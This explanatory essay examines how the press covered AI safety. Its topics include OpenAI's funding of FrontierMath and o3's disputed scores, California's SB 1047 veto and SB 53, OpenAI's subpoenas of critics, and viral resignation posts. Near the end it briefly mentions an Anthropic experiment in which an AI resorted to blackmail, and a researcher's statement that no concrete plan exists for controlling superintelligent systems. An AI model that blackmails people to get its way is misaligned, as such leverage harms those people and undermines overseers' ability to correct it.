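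The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only when o3's record score was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalizing those 50 problems. It could test any company's models and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was funding the work, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them more.

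A company with the answers could train a model on them. There is no sign that OpenAI did, but before Epoch's explanation most readers had no reason to wonder. They thought the test was independent and didn't know that OpenAI, which had the top score, owned the questions.

### Two scores for o3

On 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, Epoch published its own result of about 10%. This result is only weakly connected to OpenAI's access to the answers. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model would probably have done well in Epoch's test too.

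Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives more ordinary explanations. OpenAI ran its test on an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch used 290. OpenAI's score of more than 25% means at least 45 correct answers, while Epoch's 10% means 29. If all 180 problems were among the 290, and the released o3 could still solve the same 45 but none of the other 110, its score would have dropped to 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. So even on this extreme assumption, the change of problems accounts for less than two-thirds of the fall.

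The model had also changed, because OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December. OpenAI may also have given that version more computing power per question, or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organizes its attempts. Computing power can make a large difference, because in Epoch's setup a model gets no credit if it uses up its text allowance before submitting an answer. Epoch raised that allowance tenfold in November 2025 because models kept exceeding it.

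Extra computing power also allows more attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each problem will score about 10% with one try, but with five independent tries it will find the right answer at least once on about 41% of the problems. It then has to recognize which answer is right, for example by choosing the one it reaches most often, so its score would be lower than 41%, but could easily be well above 10%. Epoch AI later pooled 127 runs by various models and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved in at least one run.

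OpenAI's December chart had shown two scores for o3, one of them below 10%, without saying how they differed. Epoch's result was therefore close to a number that OpenAI had already published but hardly anyone had repeated. The smaller o3-mini also scored lower in Epoch's test, at 11% compared with 32% in OpenAI's. These gaps can be explained without fraud. OpenAI announced the score it got under the most favorable conditions and left out the conditions, so nobody could tell how much of the jump from 2% would reach paying customers.

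The research firm Galois, in *o3, Frontier Math, and the Future of Mathematics*, took that jump as a sign that AI might soon rival human mathematicians on some kinds of problems. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office recalled being "really freaked out" by it, but decided after seeing what o3-mini could do that people had read too much into the score.

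They had, though AI mathematics then improved very quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the main FrontierMath set and 88% on a harder one. Those scores are on a corrected test. An audit had found errors in 42% of the original problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch fixed 135 of them and removed 12. After the corrections, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed similar. Both of o3's scores came from the faulty original test, so they may have been too low.

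### System cards in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026 and published its system card the same day. The model was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that o3 had not reached eleven months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) discloses these safeguards in its introduction, so customers could learn of them as soon as they could use the model. A card published on time could still have been rushed, and seven months later Robinson complained about the rush between launches.

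The companies meant their White House promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The AI Act has begun to cover them in Europe.

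## Regulation, the argument over AI risk, and how far the stories travelled

California nearly turned similar promises into law in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model it directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill passed the state Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

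The fight over the bill was partly about how seriously to take people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Their opponents call them "doomers", a label many of them dislike, or "decels" if they want to slow AI down. "Effective accelerationists" want to speed it up. TechCrunch put all three terms in the headline of an article by Alex Wilhelm in November 2023, the month OpenAI's board fired Altman. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cited the article.

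### Why SB 1047 failed

One claim about SB 1047 was that it could send startup founders to jail. It grew out of an early draft that required developers to certify to a new state agency that a model was safe. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned on its site, a16z, that developers could be jailed for perjury if they misrepresented a model's capabilities to the agency. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, promoted the much broader claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

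Brookings, a Washington think tank, explained why this was wrong. In California, people commit perjury only if they willfully state something they know is false, so a developer who made an honest mistake would not have been guilty. The industry group Chamber of Progress made a more reasonable complaint in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It objected that developers would have to vouch for a model before testing it, and for every app that anyone might later build with it. That is a good argument for redrafting the certificate, though few startups would have had to sign one, because few spend $100 million on training a model.

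The Nation (2024) also disputed the jail claim, six weeks before the veto. It reported that none of the major AI companies supported the bill, and that Google and Meta had taken unusually strong positions against it. Supporters therefore tended to blame industry pressure when the bill failed.

In Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that doomers provoked a backlash from academics and startups by frightening politicians in 2023 and then asking for extreme laws. Her best example is a proposal by the Center for AI Safety to ban open models trained with more than 10²³ operations. The ban would have covered Llama 2, which Meta had already released and which had not caused a catastrophe.

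But the threshold in SB 1047 was a thousand times higher. The legislature had passed the bill by large majorities a month before the veto, so if there was a general backlash, it hadn't reached most of California's lawmakers. Ben Landau-Taylor offered a third explanation in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium Magazine, 2025), arguing that the movement's own efforts had only accelerated AI development. This would be a more serious failure than losing one bill, but it doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed it.

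In a three-page letter, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

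The demand for evidence in Newsom's veto letter supports Weiss-Blatt's account, but the rest of the letter fits it badly. Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Acting on his worry about smaller models would have meant regulating more companies. Still, the letter doesn't rule out industry pressure, because a governor who had given in to lobbyists would not have said so in a veto message.

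A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that the law requires certain developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they deploy or substantially modify a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law now requires those companies to do much of what Google had promised voluntarily and delivered late.

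### Accusations against the safety groups

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, thought that laws like this served Anthropic. In a post on 14 October 2025, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to write rules that suit it, such as rules it can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

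Both charges had some basis. Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53, and it had opposed a proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Because so many AI companies are in California, its laws also affect people who have no vote there. But Anthropic has to obey SB 53 too, so Sacks would need to show that the law hurts startups more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the claims about its policies inaccurate. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm owns a stake in Anthropic, defended it as "one of the good guys".

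#### The money

In November 2025 Sacks went further, claiming that a campaign costing more than $1 billion had produced Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks took this from Weiss-Blatt's research on donors in the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do the most good. Anyone who cites both Sacks and the Techdirt article is therefore relying on Weiss-Blatt for both.

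On Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt put the total at $1.6 billion. In her endnotes, she attributes about $780 million to Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, and $665 million, about two-fifths of the total, to a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Money received isn't necessarily spent on persuasion. The institute was planning to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety content, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), and the donation would cover more than 500 years of spending at that rate.

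Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits. It funded some technical research, which is hard to call propaganda.

Safety groups do pay to reach people, though, and it works. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Hank Green, who makes SciShow, still said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. On the other side of the argument, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have backed super PACs (political funds with no limit on donations) that accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress.

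Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence about the influence of American donors. If their campaign had caused the distrust, extinction should also rank high among Americans' worries about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked it lowest, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation has an interest in showing that more outreach is needed, but its finding still counts against Sacks's argument.

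#### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that a rival was paying some of its critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena for documents from OpenAI as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53. The San Francisco Standard reported the subpoena in September. Calvin went public in October, after Newsom had signed the bill, and accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

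Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit, and Kwon said that because Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, it was reasonable to ask whether a competitor was behind it. The Decoder reported that he also denied OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to harmonize the bill with other standards. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted the largest labs from important requirements.

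Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it and refused to hand over documents. According to Calvin, OpenAI never followed up. OpenAI had also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which seem unnecessary for finding out whether Musk was paying Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

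Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, also received a subpoena. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Kwon, responding to Encode rather than Johnston, published an excerpt that he said showed all of OpenAI's requests for documents. If Johnston's description is accurate, former employees who talked to a watchdog group had reason to fear that OpenAI would find out. Many of the stories about OpenAI's safety teams depend on such people.

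### From the veto to Coxon's post

The movement's defeat in 2024 now looks temporary. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a new frontier model later made administration officials reconsider their view that safety fears were overblown.

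In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared that figure with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's thread in May 2024 and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

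Coxon's argument was much the same as theirs, but people were angrier about AI by the time he made it. Polls show that a majority of Americans came to oppose data centers in February and March 2026, largely after attention to Sharma's post had faded. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. Someone who is angry about a power bill may share a post about extinction without having thought much about the risk.

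Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Leike. They also don't show that 100 million people agreed with him or even saw the post, since one person can view it several times. Presentation can matter as much as content. The YouTuber Drew Spartz told an audience of content creators that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views.

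Coxon's colleagues provided better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, and the safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Both were in a position to know whether there was a plan. Hubinger also estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but that is a judgment he can't check just by working at Anthropic.

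Leike and Coxon could both reach the public without a news site. A reporter could still add a lot, for instance by finding out what was in Anthropic's plans for superintelligence, but most people would have seen the post first.

### Altman's "lights out" remark

Some widely repeated statements began as answers to a journalist's question. At an event in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, Connie Loizos asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the worst was "lights out for all of us".

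Loizos held the interview for StrictlyVC, her own newsletter and events business, rather than for TechCrunch, where she was Silicon Valley editor at the time and is now editor-in-chief. TechCrunch bought StrictlyVC that August and promoted her, according to Axios' *TechCrunch acquires StrictlyVC, appoints Connie Loizos to lead* (2023).

The credit became less clear as the remark spread. Jackson's Business Insider article, *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot ChatGPT says the worst-case*, named both Loizos and StrictlyVC. PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out* credited StrictlyVC via Yahoo Finance. Fortune's first article, Bove's (2023) *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, mentioned only "a VC event in San Francisco", but Shin (2023) credited StrictlyVC when she used the remark in Fortune that June.

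The meaning also shifted slightly. PC Gamer's headline presented it as a warning about misuse, whereas in Bove's version Altman gave no cause. The outlets also quoted his best case differently, though he may well have said both versions. In Fortune, it was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", while in PC Gamer and Business Insider it was so good that he found it hard to imagine.

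Speakers can't easily deny what they said in a live interview. But an executive on stage can answer a broad question with a memorable line that commits the company to nothing, and a host who needs famous guests has some reason not to press. Altman told the audience how bad things could get, but the quotations don't include how likely he thought that was or what OpenAI would do about it. TechCrunch got a more useful answer from Google by asking about one missing model card.

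### Evidence of influence

Credit from other outlets is the easiest kind of influence to find. Fortune credited TechCrunch for the count of remaining founders in its August 2024 article on the departures from OpenAI, and The Blaze credited TechCrunch for the claim about Superalignment's missing compute. Such credits show that other journalists found a story useful, but they probably understate how far it spread, since a writer can easily leave out the original source, as Bove did with StrictlyVC.

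It would mean more if a government relied on TechCrunch's reporting in a law or an official report, but there seems to be no known case of this involving AI safety. Newsom's veto message cites no news outlet and gives no source for its statement that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so officials may use reporting without citing it.

The closest thing to evidence that TechCrunch's reporting influenced regulation is the British lawmakers' open letter to Google. PauseAI, which published the letter, also used the "experimental" explanation that Google had given TechCrunch, so TechCrunch's question may well have helped shape the lawmakers' demands. But an open letter isn't a law, and the lawmakers could have objected to the missing model card without knowing Google's explanation.

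Finding out whether the articles changed anyone's mind would take an experiment, and comprehension questions would help show whether people understood what they read. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses packets of articles, including a "doomsday" packet with a New York Times story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the technology's dangers.

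Researchers could do the same with TechCrunch by randomly assigning people to read either its story about Superalignment's compute or an article on an unrelated subject, then asking both groups how much they trust OpenAI. Even a clear difference would only show the story's effect on people asked to read it, and most of the public never opened it. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, or to have published a study that samples TechCrunch's AI coverage and measures its effect on readers.
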